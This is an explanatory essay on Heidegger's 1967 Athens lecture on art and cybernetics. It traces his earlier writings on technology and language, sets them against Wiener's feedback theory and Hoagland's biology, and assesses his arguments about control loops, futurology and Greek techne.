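# Heidegger's 1967 Athens Lecture on Art and Cybernetics

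## Cybernetics and Heidegger's view of it before 1967

On 4 April 1967 the German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave a lecture at the Academy of Sciences and Arts in Athens titled "Die Herkunft der Kunst und die Bestimmung des Denkens", roughly "The Origin of Art and the Determination of Thinking". He asked where art came from in ancient Greece, and what art and thinking can still be once scientists picture the world as a system of processes that steer one another. He took this picture from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s.

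Heidegger (1889–1976) taught for most of his career at Freiburg and made his name with *Being and Time* (1927), a book about what it means for anything to be. From the 1930s he approached this question historically, asking how things had shown themselves to people in different ages, from the Greeks to the age of technology. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933, served as rector of Freiburg University until 1934 and remained a party member until 1945.

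### Wiener's control loop

In January 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published an article that presented feedback as a new category for the study of behaviour. Hans-Christian von Herrmann, in *Einführung*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. The idea that carried over into peacetime was that the behaviour of both living things and machines can be described as feedback. Lasse Scherffig (2009) corrects Wiener's account, which left out the control engineers who had already arrived at a single concept of feedback before the war.

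Feedback means returning information about a process's result to whatever steers the process. For example, if a room is at 16 degrees and the target is 20, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the target and finds an error of 4 degrees, and the heater runs long enough to halve that error. The room is now at 18, and the next two corrections bring it to 19 and then 19.5. After *n* corrections the remaining error is 4/2ⁿ degrees, so ten rounds leave less than a hundredth of a degree. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 17, the loop starts again from an error of 3 and brings the room to 18.5. It responds only to the change in temperature and does not detect the open window itself. Engineers call such an outside influence a disturbance.

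A circle of this kind, in which a steered process sends back its result and receives a correction, is a control loop (*Regelkreis* in German). Wiener also allowed for loops that change their own rule. Suppose the controller stores its past results and begins to remove three quarters of the error each time because halving it is slow. The room then goes from 16 to 19 to 19.75 degrees. Wiener called this higher-level feedback "learning", as Baptiste Rappin (2021) shows in *D’univocité en rétroaction*. The description was attractive because it fits so many things, including a thermostat, a body that holds its temperature and a pupil who does better after a bad mark. Wiener doubted that it would work for whole societies.

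### Enframing and standing reserve

Heidegger had worked out his view of technology before he took up cybernetics. On 1 December 1949 he gave four lectures to a club in Bremen, including one titled "Das Gestell". Edwin Alexander recounts in *Martin Heidegger's The Question About Technic* (1973) that Heidegger later revised this lecture into *The Question Concerning Technology*. Heidegger delivered the revised version on 18 November 1953 at the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts.

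Heidegger begins with the ordinary view that technology is a human activity and a means to an end. He accepts this as correct but thinks it misses that every technology also makes things show up in a particular way, which he calls revealing. A Greek silversmith making a chalice considered the silver, the shape and the rite in which people would use the vessel, and so brought it into view as what it was. Modern technology also reveals, but by challenging, which means demanding that nature supply energy people can extract and store. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas people stockpile coal so that its heat can make steam to run a factory. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger allows that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but as a sight on call for the holiday industry's tour groups.

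Heidegger calls whatever stands ready in this way, available and replaceable on demand, standing reserve (*Bestand*). He calls the demand behind it enframing (*Gestell*). Wanda Torres Gregory's *Heidegger On Traditional Language And Technological Language* summarizes enframing as a demand that challenges human beings to challenge nature. People therefore do not manage enframing from outside.

The contrast with older technology is less sharp than Heidegger suggests. Medieval millers dammed streams to have water on call, and a mill pond stores energy. His better criterion is that modern technology works as a chain. It unlocks energy, transforms it, stores it, distributes it and switches it about again, and each step has to keep the others in order. He concludes that "regulating and securing" are the chief characteristics of this kind of revealing. The German word for "regulating" is *Steuerung*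 (steering), which he later also used for the basic trait of cybernetics.

The 1953 lecture anticipates cybernetics in a second way. Heidegger says that modern physics needs nature to report itself in some calculable form and to remain available "as a system of information". In his 1981 essay *Heidegger über Sprache und Information*, Rafael Capurro draws attention to how this changes the idea of a cause. For the Greeks, a cause helped to bring something into appearance, and for later philosophers it produced an effect. In physics, on Heidegger's account, it shrinks to a report that certain stocks are in place, either at the same time or one after another.

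### When did he first speak of cybernetics?

In *Heidegger ante la era de la cibernética (inteligencia artificial)*, Juan José Sanguineti (2026) dates the first reference to cybernetics that he knows of in Heidegger to 1962. Jacques Derrida told an interviewer that Heidegger had spoken of cybernetics all his life, a remark that Rappin quotes and calls somewhat anachronistic. The passages from the 1950s that Capurro and Rappin collect support Sanguineti's date for the word, since they discuss information, computers and formal languages but never name cybernetics. An earlier mention may still turn up in a letter or a notebook.

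Heidegger took up the theme before he used the word "cybernetics". In his lectures of 1955–56 on the principle of reason (the principle that nothing is without a reason), he said that the definition of language as information had provided the justification for building large computers. He also played on the word "information", saying that it informs people and at the same time forms them, because it arranges them and their stocks to secure human rule over the earth. In a 1957 text on the poet Johann Peter Hebel, he wrote about the "language machine", meaning calculating and translating machines. Unlike a tape recorder, which only stores speech, the language machine, he thought, regulates in advance how people can use language at all, so people who believe they master the machine may in fact be mastered by it.

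### Language as signal: the 1962 lecture

According to Jakob Meier's *Technische Sprache bei Martin Heidegger* (2013), Heidegger lectured on traditional and technological language at a state academy for teacher training in Schwäbisch Hall on 18 July 1962. He told his audience of vocational school science teachers that a computer works with sequences of signs, and that engineers reduce each sequence to a series of yes-or-no decisions that electrical pulses can carry. For this to work, every sign must have exactly one meaning and every combination of signs must express exactly one statement. Language is then reduced to a fast and reliable but abstract kind of writing that can be transcribed into the formulas of a logical calculus. He used Morse code as an illustration.

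Heidegger then turned to Wiener, quoting a German translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener had written that to live effectively is to live with adequate information, that learning is a form of feedback, and that human beings share language, to a certain degree, with the machines they have built. Heidegger did not dispute that machines exchange signals, but he objected that Wiener's claim about shared language assumes language is nothing more than the transmission of signals. For Heidegger, to say something is first of all to show it, to let it appear to someone. A signal is a reduced form of showing, and it works only among those to whom things have already appeared as something in particular. Reducing language to signals seemed to him an attack on language and, because human beings live in language, a threat to them.

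Capurro sets Heidegger's argument next to a more technical one on the same side by the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The language used to explain a calculus can itself be turned into a calculus, but explaining that calculus takes a further language. However often this is repeated, the last explanation is in ordinary language, whose speakers must already be able to tell true sentences from false ones. Heidegger noted the usual reply in 1959, which is that information theorists concede this dependence on natural language but regard it as temporary. Weizsäcker's argument shows that formal languages need ordinary language to explain them, but not that ordinary speech contains something no machine could ever process. Heidegger's larger claim, that the reduction threatens the human essence, depends on his own account of saying as showing.

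### A new fundamental science: the 1964 lecture

In *The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking* (1964), Heidegger looks beyond language to philosophy and the sciences as a whole. He says that philosophy has reached its end, by which he means the place where its whole history gathers into its most extreme possibility, not its decline. Sciences have been separating from philosophy since the Greeks, he argues, and psychology, sociology and logic have now become independent too. He says one needs no gift of prophecy to see that a new fundamental science, cybernetics, will soon determine and guide all of them.

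Heidegger chooses cybernetics, rather than physics for example, because it suits the modern idea of the human being as one who acts in society. He defines it as the theory of how to steer the planning and arrangement of human labour, which is much narrower than Wiener's definition. He writes that cybernetics turns language into an exchange of news and the arts into "regulated-regulating instruments of information". He does not develop the phrase about the arts here.

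### The Amriswil talk of 1965

Heidegger gave his clearest account of how cybernetics reorganises the sciences in a talk at a celebration for the Swiss psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger in Amriswil on 30 October 1965. He later expanded the talk slightly for print, and Richard Capobianco and Marie Göbel translated it as *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking* (2010).

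Heidegger says that philosophy is breaking up into independent sciences: symbolic logic, semantics, psychology, sociology, cultural anthropology, political science, poetics, and technology. Researchers in these fields, and in the older sciences too, come under pressure to present their different subjects as the same kind of event, a process of steering and information. Cybernetics is the science of that process, so in his view it reunites the fields that have separated from philosophy.

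The new unity of the sciences differs in kind from the old one. Descartes had compared knowledge to a tree with metaphysics as its root, so that the sciences belonged together because their principles had a common ground. A physiologist, an economist and an engineer who all work with control loops share a useful diagram but no such first principle. Heidegger therefore says that the unity of the sciences is "no longer the unity of ground" but is technical in the strict sense. In 1964 he had spoken of a new fundamental science. Now he says that cybernetics can no longer be described as a grounding science at all, which looks like a correction, or at least a refinement.

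Information, steering and feedback also change the concepts scientists used to explain things: ground and consequence, cause and effect. Heidegger finds this change almost uncanny. He gives no example, but the heated room illustrates it. The temperature determines what the heater does and the heater determines the temperature, so there is little point in asking which is the cause. It matters more whether the loop keeps the room at 20 degrees. An engineer could fairly object that each step in the loop is still ordinary cause and effect. Heidegger's claim is compatible with this if it is about which concepts lead research, as he seems to mean it. He adds that scientists now treat their basic categories as working models, measure a model's truth by its effect on the progress of research, and deny that the categories describe what things are. On his account, philosophy, which used to ask what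 things are, becomes superfluous, and even the old complaint that philosophers lag behind the natural sciences no longer makes sense.

Heidegger expects cybernetics to take in the humanities next, because the concept of information is broad enough to cover them and people increasingly go to the past only for information. He also expects resistance, since people who understand themselves as free historical beings will not readily let cybernetics define them. Cyberneticians admit that the questions are difficult but consider them solvable in principle, and meanwhile enter the human being into the calculation as "a disturbing factor". In the example of the room, this is the person who opens the window. The loop can compensate each time he does so, or it can regulate his behaviour as well. Heidegger expects the second, in a form that nobody need experience as compulsion. He thinks planners will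 redefine freedom as something planned, and therefore steerable, because in a technical world this seems the only freedom that still offers industrial society a humane way to live. Sanguineti reports that Heidegger made a similar remark to the psychiatrists he taught in Zollikon, near Zurich, in the 1960s, telling them that consciousness already counts as a disturbing factor.

Heidegger traces the end of philosophy to a long change in how things are present to people, not to the work of cyberneticians. The Greeks experienced a thing as something that emerges, stays a while and passes away. With Descartes it became an object for a human subject. Today it is present as something one can order for use, and objects dissolve into standing reserve. He argues that people could conceive of a universal science of steering only once everything already counted as orderable. Cybernetics is therefore,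 for him, a sign of the end of philosophy, and its practitioners cannot use their own concepts to think about the change on which it depends.

Heidegger also rejects sociologists' habit of tracing everything back to industrial society, as if it were a collective subject that makes the technical world for its own purposes. He argues that society is neither subject nor object, because the demand that turns things into stock governs society too. In his view, human beings look like the masters of technology but are its servants, although it also needs them.

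Heidegger offers no case study of a discipline that cybernetics had reorganised, but Rappin's history gives his view some support. In 1942, and again from 1946 to 1953, the Macy Foundation brought Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann together with neurologists, anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists to find a common scientific language. Concepts from these meetings spread to molecular biology, economics, family therapy and artificial intelligence. The name cybernetics faded, so Heidegger was wrong if he expected a science of that name to rule the others, but he was much more nearly right about the concepts.

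Heidegger's claim that orderability is the last possible phase in the history of presence is weaker. He calls it the last because the challenging power itself becomes visible in it, above all in what it does to human beings. That may be a reason to think about orderability now, but it hardly proves that nothing else can follow, and he says in the same passage that no one can decide whether further transformations are coming.

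### The *Spiegel* interview

On 23 September 1966 Heidegger gave an interview to the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, on condition that it appear only after his death. It was published on 31 May 1976, so nobody in the Athens audience could have read it. The interviewers asked why philosophy no longer seemed to have any effect on society. Heidegger answered that the sciences had taken over its role, and that one would first have to clarify what it means for thinking to have an effect, and to distinguish causing from prompting, helping and hindering. He added that philosophy was dissolving into the individual sciences of psychology, logic and political science. When the interviewers asked what now takes philosophy's place, he replied, "Cybernetics."

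The answer is shorthand for what Heidegger had said at Amriswil, though on its own it sounds like a provocation or a joke. In both, philosophy dissolves into the sciences and cybernetics succeeds it, but the answer lists fewer sciences. He meant that cybernetics now unified the sciences, not that cyberneticians had begun to answer philosophical questions. He also told the interviewers of his shock at pictures of the Earth taken from the moon. Howard Caygill asks whether this shock disturbed his thinking at all, and concludes that the pictures seem only to have confirmed his existing view that cybernetics had succeeded philosophy. The conversation also touched on modern art and on what thinking can still do, and he took up both in Athens six months later.

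## The Athens lecture's account of a cybernetic world

Heidegger travelled to Athens with other members of the Berlin Academy of Arts, at the invitation of the Greek government. He was 77, though Vaughan's *Heidegger's Late Address on Art* gives his age as 78. A Professor Theodorakopoulos welcomed the guests. In *Poreklo umetnosti in določitev mišljenja*, Samo Krušič's Slovenian translation of the revised lecture, Heidegger begins by thanking the hosts on the group's behalf. Playing on the German words *danken* (to thank) and *denken* (to think), he says the guests will give their thanks by thinking together with the Athenians about the Greek world, where Western art and science began. He grants that this world is long past, but he believes that a beginning governs in advance everything that comes out of it, so the Greek beginning still governs the age of scientific technology.

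Heidegger announces three questions. What can Athena, the city's goddess, tell people about the origin of art in Greece? What is the state of art today, measured against that origin? And what determines the thinking that now tries to trace that origin? He discusses cybernetics under the second question and returns to it at the start of his answer to the third.

Heidegger approaches the cybernetic world through art. He says that modern artworks no longer grow out of the limits of one people's world, but belong to a world civilization that scientific technology designs and runs. He asks what a "scientific world" is before he will say whether artists now answer to it as Greek artists once answered to their own world.

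### The victory of method

Heidegger takes his answer from a note Nietzsche wrote in the 1880s, later printed in *The Will to Power*. According to Nietzsche, what distinguishes the nineteenth century is the victory of scientific method over science, rather than the victory of science. By method, Heidegger means the decision, made before any research, about what can count as an object of research. People usually think of method as a tool that scientists apply to a subject they already have.

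Falling bodies illustrate this, though Heidegger does not mention them. For Aristotle, a stone fell because heavy things belong below. Galileo treated the fall as a relation between distance and time, which physicists now write as *h* = ½*gt*², with *g* at about 9.8 metres per second squared. Ignoring air resistance, a stone, an apple or a man dropped from 20 metres lands after roughly two seconds. Before Galileo could measure anything, he had to decide that distance and time were what mattered about falling, regardless of whether the falling body was a stone or a man.

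For Heidegger, modern method requires above all that whatever scientists study be calculable throughout and open to experimental test. The separate sciences all follow this requirement in their procedures, so he speaks of a victory of method over science. He says this victory contains a decision that only what scientists can demonstrate, meaning what they can calculate, counts as truly real. The victory began only in Europe, in the seventeenth century, with Galileo and Newton.

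Heidegger moves too quickly from a rule for research to a claim about what is real. A physicist can leave a falling man's fear out of the equation without thinking the fear unreal. Heidegger supplies part of the missing argument later, when he discusses the authority of science. He says this authority is anonymous and that people treat it as untouchable. In his account, it rests on the victory of method, and the evidence for the method is the efficiency of research that the method itself directs, so nothing the method excludes can count against it. This is a decent argument about what a modern society takes seriously, but it does not show that scientists believe only calculable things exist.

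Heidegger also defines method as a challenging of the world that makes it completely available to human beings. He had used the word "challenging" in his 1953 lecture on technology, and availability is close to what he called standing reserve. But *postavje*, the usual Slovenian word for enframing (*Gestell*), does not appear in Krušič's translation, so Heidegger seems to have presented the idea in Athens without naming it.

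### From calculation to steering

In Heidegger's account, cybernetics is the most extreme victory of method so far. The word comes from the Greek *kybernetes*, a helmsman, and Heidegger draws on this meaning when he says that "the basic feature of all calculable world processes is steering" (translated in *A Heideggerian Critique of Cyberbeing*, Polt 2015). One process steers another by sending it information, and feedback to the first process completes a control loop. This loop is therefore the basic trait of the world as cyberneticians picture it, and it makes automation possible.

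An engineer in the audience would have accepted most of this account. Heidegger adds the claim that cyberneticians assume in advance that the world has this structure, much as Galileo assumed in advance that falling was a matter of distance and time. A researcher who comes across something new, such as a hormone, a price or a family quarrel, already expects to find a feedback loop in it.

He concludes that the difference between automatic machines and living beings disappears into a uniform process of information. The American biologist Hudson Hoagland had published almost exactly this view three years earlier in *Science and the New Humanism* (1964). Hoagland defined purpose as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, meaning feedback that counteracts a deviation. By this definition, thermostats, guided missiles and computers all have purposes. Hoagland answered the objection that engineers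 put the purpose there by saying that engineers got their own purposes from natural selection, which has none.

Two things can fit the same description and still differ. A dog and a heated room both hold their temperature, but the dog dies if the regulation fails, and nobody chose its temperature. Heidegger would not have disputed this, since he says only that the difference vanishes in the world *as cybernetics represents it*. Hoagland's definition does leave out the fact that the dog's life depends on the regulation.

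Heidegger's move from calculation to control is also questionable. He writes that the "universal calculability" of the living and lifeless world means its controllability, but one is often possible without the other. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead but can do nothing about it. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting who will open a window, and engineers value feedback because it lets them control what they cannot calculate beforehand. Heidegger could answer that the feedback loop still requires the room to be represented as a single number, its temperature. But this supports only the weaker claim that cybernetic control requires something measurable, not the claim that calculability and controllability are the same.

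### The widest loop and the stored program

Human beings have a special place in this world. Heidegger says modern philosophers conceive of the human being as a subject who works on the world as a set of objects. Information about each change the subject makes then comes back to him. For instance, a fishing fleet buys larger nets and takes more cod, the next catch is smaller, and the owners change their plans. In cybernetic terms, the old relation between subject and object has become an exchange of information. Heidegger calls "man and world" the widest control loop because every other loop people set up lies inside it.

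Heidegger then turns to genetics, because a science of human beings that follows the method must start where experiment can most securely meet the demand for calculation, in biochemistry and biophysics. This science regards the germ cell as what is decisively alive in a human life. Biologists no longer think of the germ cell as a tiny copy of the finished creature. They have found in its genes a plan of life, a stored program for development. Scientists already know the alphabet of this program, he says, and speak of an archive of genetic information. This knowledge makes them confident that they will one day produce and breed human beings technically. Heidegger puts the biochemists' entry into the genes on the same track as the physicists' splitting of the atom.

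Heidegger had worried about this since at least 1955, when, as Sanguineti recounts, he quoted in a speech the American chemist Stanley's prediction that life would soon be in the hands of the chemist. Heidegger called the prospect an attack on human life compared with which the hydrogen bomb meant little. In the Heraclitus seminar that he and the philosopher Eugen Fink held in Freiburg in 1966–67, Fink brought up genes that behave cybernetically and remarked that pharmacists might one day govern the world. Heidegger mostly asked questions in that exchange, including what "information" means, but he took up the subject himself in Athens.

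Heidegger's description of the science is fair for 1967, but it makes the step from reading the genetic code to steering heredity look shorter than it was. In *Bewußte Steuerung der menschlichen Evolution*, the Jesuit writer Overhage cites biologists' estimates that they had identified about 100 human genes, out of a total that some put as high as a million. Overhage also quotes the biologist Beermann, who in 1963 compared a DNA molecule to a punched paper tape and the working chromosome to the machinery that copies and reads it. Biologists could know the alphabet on the tape without knowing how to run the machinery. A control loop also needs a target, and biologists who wanted to improve humanity could not agree on one. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson denied that a single best set of genes could exist.

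### An American researcher

Heidegger contrasts the biologists' confidence with another note by Nietzsche, from 1884, which describes man as the animal not yet finished. He takes the note to mean both that nobody has yet established what a human being essentially is and that human existence is not secure. Yet he says that an American researcher, whom he does not name, now announces that man will be the only animal able to steer its own evolution.

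Hoagland is the best candidate for the researcher Heidegger mentions. His article in *Science* of 10 January 1964 opens by saying that man's unique characteristic among animals is the "ability to direct and control his own evolution". He had also spoken at a London symposium in November 1962, whose proceedings Ciba published as *Man and His Future* (1963). A German edition followed in 1966, as Quenzer (1967) notes in *Kritisches zur biologischen Futurologie*, so a remark of this kind could have reached Heidegger in German shortly before he went to Athens. The match is close but imperfect, because Hoagland writes in the present tense and Heidegger's researcher speaks of the future. The idea was also common. Overhage found it in Simpson, who was also American, in Julian Huxley, and in several others.

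If Hoagland is the source, Heidegger changed the meaning of the remark by placing it next to a mention of the germ cell. Hoagland distinguished biological from cultural evolution, and his argument hardly involves breeding. Most of his article concerns cultural evolution, which works through tools, writing, institutions and new ideas. He thought it ran thousands of times faster than genetic change and depended on people's freedom to dissent.

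### Futurology and the prolonged present

Heidegger says that cyberneticians have to admit, for now, that they cannot completely steer human existence. He repeats the phrase from his 1965 talk about the human being as a disturbing factor, and adds that the disturbance comes from people's apparently free planning and acting. But science, he says, has also taken hold of this field. Futurologists calculate what awaits human beings so that planners can arrange it. Sanguineti takes the "very recent discipline" in this passage for genetics, but Heidegger names futurology in the sentence before.

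In the third part of the lecture, Heidegger asks what sort of future this is. He answers that futurologists work it out from the present and for the present, so it can only be an extension of the present. For example, if a town of 100,000 people grows by 3 per cent a year, it will have 100,000 × 1.03²⁰ inhabitants after 20 years, or about 180,600, and the council builds schools for that number. The calculation uses only what is known today, so it cannot show whether the townspeople will come to want something different from a town, or no town at all. In Heidegger's view, people who plan this way remain confined to possibilities they have calculated themselves.

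Quenzer, writing for a Protestant research centre in Stuttgart five months after the lecture, gives examples more extreme than anything in Heidegger. Some biologists had calculated that without intervention humanity's heredity would deteriorate in about ten generations to that of the worst-irradiated survivors of Hiroshima, and they continued the projection for a thousand years. One proposal at the London symposium was to make entire populations infertile by putting a chemical in their food. Couples would then apply for the antidote, and committees of experts would decide who received it. Quenzer saw that the forecasts and the proposals were connected, because people might let biologists do more if the forecasts had frightened them. This supports Heidegger's remark that futurology and cybernetics are closely related, since a forecast can itself be a means of steering.

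A prediction can also defeat itself, according to an argument Hoagland reports from the British scientist Donald MacKay. If a physiologist knew the complete state of a man's brain, she could reliably predict what he would do only if she kept the prediction to herself. Telling him would alter his brain, and he might then do something else. If she tried to allow in advance for the effect of telling him, she would also have to allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. The argument proves less than Hoagland thought, since some announced predictions come true, such as a forecast of a bank's collapse that leads its customers to withdraw their money. Still, it gives a reason, from the science of the time, why human action might continue to disturb the calculation. Heidegger calls human freedom only apparent when he describes the cybernetic view, and he does not consider any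 such reason.

### Is industrial society a subject?

Heidegger says that cyberneticians and futurologists both start from the human being as a social being, and that by society they mean industrial society. He calls this society the subject to which the whole world of objects relates. He sees it as subjectivity raised to its extreme, in which humanity relies only on itself and on the institutions it has made out of its own life. He disagrees with those who suppose that modern man has got beyond the self-centred individual by understanding himself socially, because he thinks the self has only grown larger.

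A planning office deciding what to do with a valley may weigh electricity, farmland and tourism against one another. It consults everyone, so in that sense nobody is being selfish. But each consideration refers to some human need, and the valley matters only as a means of meeting it. Replacing "I" with "we" changes who benefits, but human need is still the measure. Heidegger's description fits this case well, though it fits less well with the conflicts inside any actual industrial society, where owners, workers and governments pursue different ends and no single subject decides.

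Heidegger's claim in Athens that industrial society is a subject also contradicts what he had said eighteen months earlier. In the Amriswil talk of 1965, he insisted that industrial society "is neither subject nor object". The two texts can be partly reconciled. In 1965 he allowed that society still largely *thinks of itself* as a subject, and perhaps in Athens he describes this self-understanding from within. He also says in Athens that industrial society can be what it is only by submitting to the standards of a science that cybernetics dominates, which makes it a rather dependent subject. But the contradiction remains, because he says in Athens that society is a subject, not merely that it appears to be one, and he repeats the point in the third part, where society has made itself the unconditional measure of all objectivity.

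The most likely explanation is that the two texts reach cybernetics by different routes. In the 1965 Amriswil talk, Heidegger reached it through the end of philosophy, in a history where objects have already dissolved into stock, so a subject has nothing left to stand over against. In Athens he started from method, which secures a world of objects for human use and so almost automatically brings in a subject. Starting there let him say more about particular sciences, and the lecture discusses genetics, futurology and the loop of man and world, all missing from the 1965 account. But it omits the earlier talk's clearest statement that nobody, not even society, is in charge.

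### Wiener's doubts about steering societies

Heidegger speaks in Athens as if the widest feedback loop had already closed. He says that human relations to the world, and with them the whole of social existence, lie within the domain of cybernetic science. Wiener did not believe that this science could govern large societies, and Sanguineti traces Wiener's reasons through several of his books and essays. Wiener thought that a small community whose members really communicate could keep itself in balance up to a point, but that a large one could not. He expected neither free markets nor authoritarian governments to solve this problem. He thought it more likely that powerful, unscrupulous people would gain control for a while, and that disorder would limit even their control.

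Wiener also argued that feedback works only if the report arrives soon enough to be useful, and that people are slow to discover the harm that fast, self-correcting machines may do. Suppose again that the heated room has a target of 20 degrees and has stood at 16 for a while, and that the controller, which can now cool as well as heat, corrects half the error each round. If its readings are three rounds old, it keeps heating after the room has reached its target. The temperature climbs through 18, 20, 22 and 24 to 25 degrees, drops to 14, and then rises past 27. The rule that earlier brought the room smoothly to its target now produces wider and wider swings. Wiener added that for an event like nuclear war there would be no earlier readings at all, since nobody has experience of one to learn from.

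Heidegger can reply that he is describing a projection of the world, a decision about how things must show themselves to research, which can prevail even where control fails. When planners fail to steer a city, they usually conclude that they need better data and faster reports. Wiener's own doubts support Heidegger here. Wiener explained society's resistance to the control loop in terms of information, balance and delay, so he still pictured society as a control loop, though one that works badly.

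If, as this reply holds, neither the success nor the failure of control could count against the projection, then Heidegger's account is about how people think, and he cannot also use it to report that their whole social existence is already inside the loop. The reply also leaves one of his statements open to objection. He says that cyberneticians regard the human being as a disturbing factor only provisionally, until they learn to steer him fully. Wiener did not expect full control to become possible, at least for large societies, because he thought the limits came from the way feedback itself works.

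## The Greek origin of art and the way out of the control loop

Before turning to cybernetics in the Athens lecture, Heidegger described what Greek artists answered to in their work. He needed this as a standard for asking whether modern art answers to anything besides the control loop. Biemel (1996), in *Elucidações Acerca da Conferência de Heidegger*, reports that Heidegger underlined the word "beginning" twice in the manuscript. For Heidegger, a beginning is a source that people can lose touch with and, Biemel adds, cannot simply repeat.

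### Athena and the knowledge in art

Heidegger takes guidance from three Greek words for Athena. Homer calls her *polymetis*, the counsellor in many things. Heidegger understands counselling as thinking ahead about a task and caring for it so that it succeeds. On a carved panel from the temple of Zeus at Olympia, Athena helps Heracles while he holds up the sky in place of Atlas. Heidegger says she also advises the men who make tools, vessels and jewellery.

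The Greeks called such a maker a *technites*, a word they also used for builders and sculptors. These people share techne, the understanding that guides their work. A maker with techne already sees what will matter in the finished thing. The work can also be science, philosophy, a poem or a public speech. Heidegger concludes that art is techne but not technology, and that the artist is neither a technician nor a craftsman.

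Heidegger thinks the artist's knowledge needs a special kind of light, because the artist looks toward something nobody can see yet. He connects this light with Athena's second name, *glaukopis*, the bright-eyed. The Greeks used *glaukos* for the gleam of the sea, the stars and the moon, and for the shimmer of the olive tree. Athena's owl can see at night, and so Athena too can make visible what is otherwise invisible.

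Heidegger goes too far when he says techne does not mean making. In the ode by Pindar that he quotes, Athena lets the people of Rhodes surpass everyone on earth in every techne through the skill of their hands. Aristotle counted techne as a form of knowledge, but he defined it as a capacity to make things with true reasoning. Both passages support Heidegger's view that knowledge guides the work, but they don't separate that knowledge from the making.

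### Limit and physis

Heidegger's third word for Athena is *skeptomene*, the one who looks carefully or meditates. He has in mind a relief in the Acropolis Museum on which she leans on her spear and looks down at an upright stone, which he takes for a boundary stone. Archaeologists have proposed other readings, including a grave marker, but his idea of limit does not depend on what the stone is.

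Heidegger says that a limit is where a thing stops, as people usually think, and also what gathers the thing into its own character and lets it appear fully. The wall and rim of a jar, for instance, are where the clay ends, but they also make the clay a jar. Biemel points out that limit was already a decisive concept in Greek thought, so Heidegger did not invent this idea and read it into the relief.

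Athena also looks at things that take shape without a maker, such as olive trees, coastlines and mountains. The Greeks called this *physis*, which Heidegger explains as what emerges of itself into its own limits and stays there. He thinks the Roman translation *natura* and the later European concept of nature hid this meaning. He says travellers in Greece can still experience *physis* when an island or an olive tree suddenly appears before them.

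Art therefore corresponds to physis without copying it. A sculptor who copied an olive tree would only repeat what is already there. In Heidegger's account, physis brings the tree into its limits so that it can appear. Greek artists did the same for their works, which let a world appear that had not appeared before. This explains why he does not treat art as self-expression, but it does not support his claim that the world addressed human beings as physis only in Greece. Biemel concedes that one would have to compare the Greek experience with the Egyptian and the Semitic, but he does not make the comparison, and neither does Heidegger in the lecture.

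### The lightning and the helmsman

Heidegger says that Greek poets and thinkers touched on the domain where physis and techne belong together, although it stayed hidden from them. He finds a hint of this domain in fragment 64 of Heraclitus, which says that lightning steers everything. In his reading, a single stroke of lightning makes visible whatever arises of itself, each thing in its own shape. Zeus throws the lightning, and in a play by Aeschylus his daughter Athena says that she alone among the gods knows the key to the house where it is sealed.

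In the Heraclitus seminar with Eugen Fink that winter, Heidegger had compared this steering with that of the helmsman, the Greek word for whom gives "cybernetics" its name. He does not repeat the comparison in Athens. *Heraklit* (Heidegger and Fink, 1970) begins with the same fragment. In it, Fink compares the lightning to a flash on a dark night that shows every single thing at once in its definite outline. Unlike a control loop, the flash has no target and no feedback.

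Heidegger tells the seminar that steering has become so fundamental in the age of cybernetics that they need a clearer idea of it. Fink gives the example of a man bringing a ship onto a desired course. He says this always involves some force, because a ship without a rudder drifts with the wind and waves. Heidegger asks whether there is also steering without force. Fink says Zeus, who rules effortlessly and does not calculate, can steer this way, but human beings cannot. When Heidegger presses him, Fink answers that a helmsman knows and uses the currents but still needs force to keep the ship from drifting with them.

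Heidegger then asks whether cybernetics is itself steered. Fink suggests that one might think of fate or destiny, and Heidegger asks whether that kind of steering might be free of force. Building on this exchange, Polt suggests that the essence of cybernetics may not itself be cybernetic. If so, people's whole approach to the world in terms of control would come from something that does not control them and that cybernetics has no concepts for.

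Polt's suggestion is easier to understand by comparison with grammar. English grammar shapes in advance what speakers can say, though it doesn't force anyone to utter a particular sentence and no authority enforces it through feedback. A habit of seeing everything as steerable could guide engineers and planners in a similar way. But grammar has no course or destination, so "steering" in this sense loses most of its usual meaning. Polt cautiously offers his suggestion as a possibility, and Heidegger only asked the question.

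### Art as feedback

In the third part of the lecture, Heidegger returns to art and asks whether artistic statements are becoming a kind of information in and for the cybernetic world. Artists would then contribute whatever suits the continuous process of industrial society. He also asks whether a work can remain a work under these conditions, or whether people now treat it as already superseded, a stage in a creative process that regulates itself and goes on. He wonders whether the culture industry gets its legitimacy from this.

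For example, a gallery shows a painter's canvases, critics and buyers respond, and the painter adjusts the next series. Each picture matters mainly for what it contributes to the next. But such feedback is much older than industrial society. In the sixth century BC, the Athenian potter Nikosthenes modelled some of his jars on Etruscan shapes and sold them in Etruria, and Greek playwrights competed for prizes before judges. Heidegger's worry depends on the stronger claim that modern works are shaped only by the response they get, and he gives no example of such a work.

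He had been blunter in the *Spiegel* interview, where he said that everything great had come from people who had a home and were rooted in a tradition, and called contemporary literature largely destructive. When the interviewers pressed him, he denied that he meant "nihilistic" in his own sense. He also said that he could not see how modern art showed a way forward. In Athens he put his doubts as questions. Biemel insists that the question about feedback is not rhetorical and points to a danger. Still, Heidegger was hardly neutral, since he had already told his audience that modern works no longer grow out of the world of a people.

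### Why planning cannot end the enclosure

Heidegger has found in both futurology and industrial society that people are enclosed in their scientific and technical world. He brings his questions about art together by asking whether this enclosure also closes people off from the destiny that sends them into their proper role. Biemel explains that people cannot change their basic relation to things at will but need not accept it as inevitable either, so destiny in this sense is not a fixed fate.

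Planning cannot end the enclosure because planning is part of it. Suppose a government appoints a commission to free its citizens from too much planning. If the commission sets a target, surveys the citizens each year and adjusts its measures, it has built another control loop. Polt applies the argument to any act of will, since a determined effort to break free would continue the effort to control. Heidegger is suspicious even of hope, and asks in a parenthesis whether hope, if it can be a principle at all, is simply the selfishness of human subjectivity. This is probably a dig at the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who had written *The Principle of Hope*.

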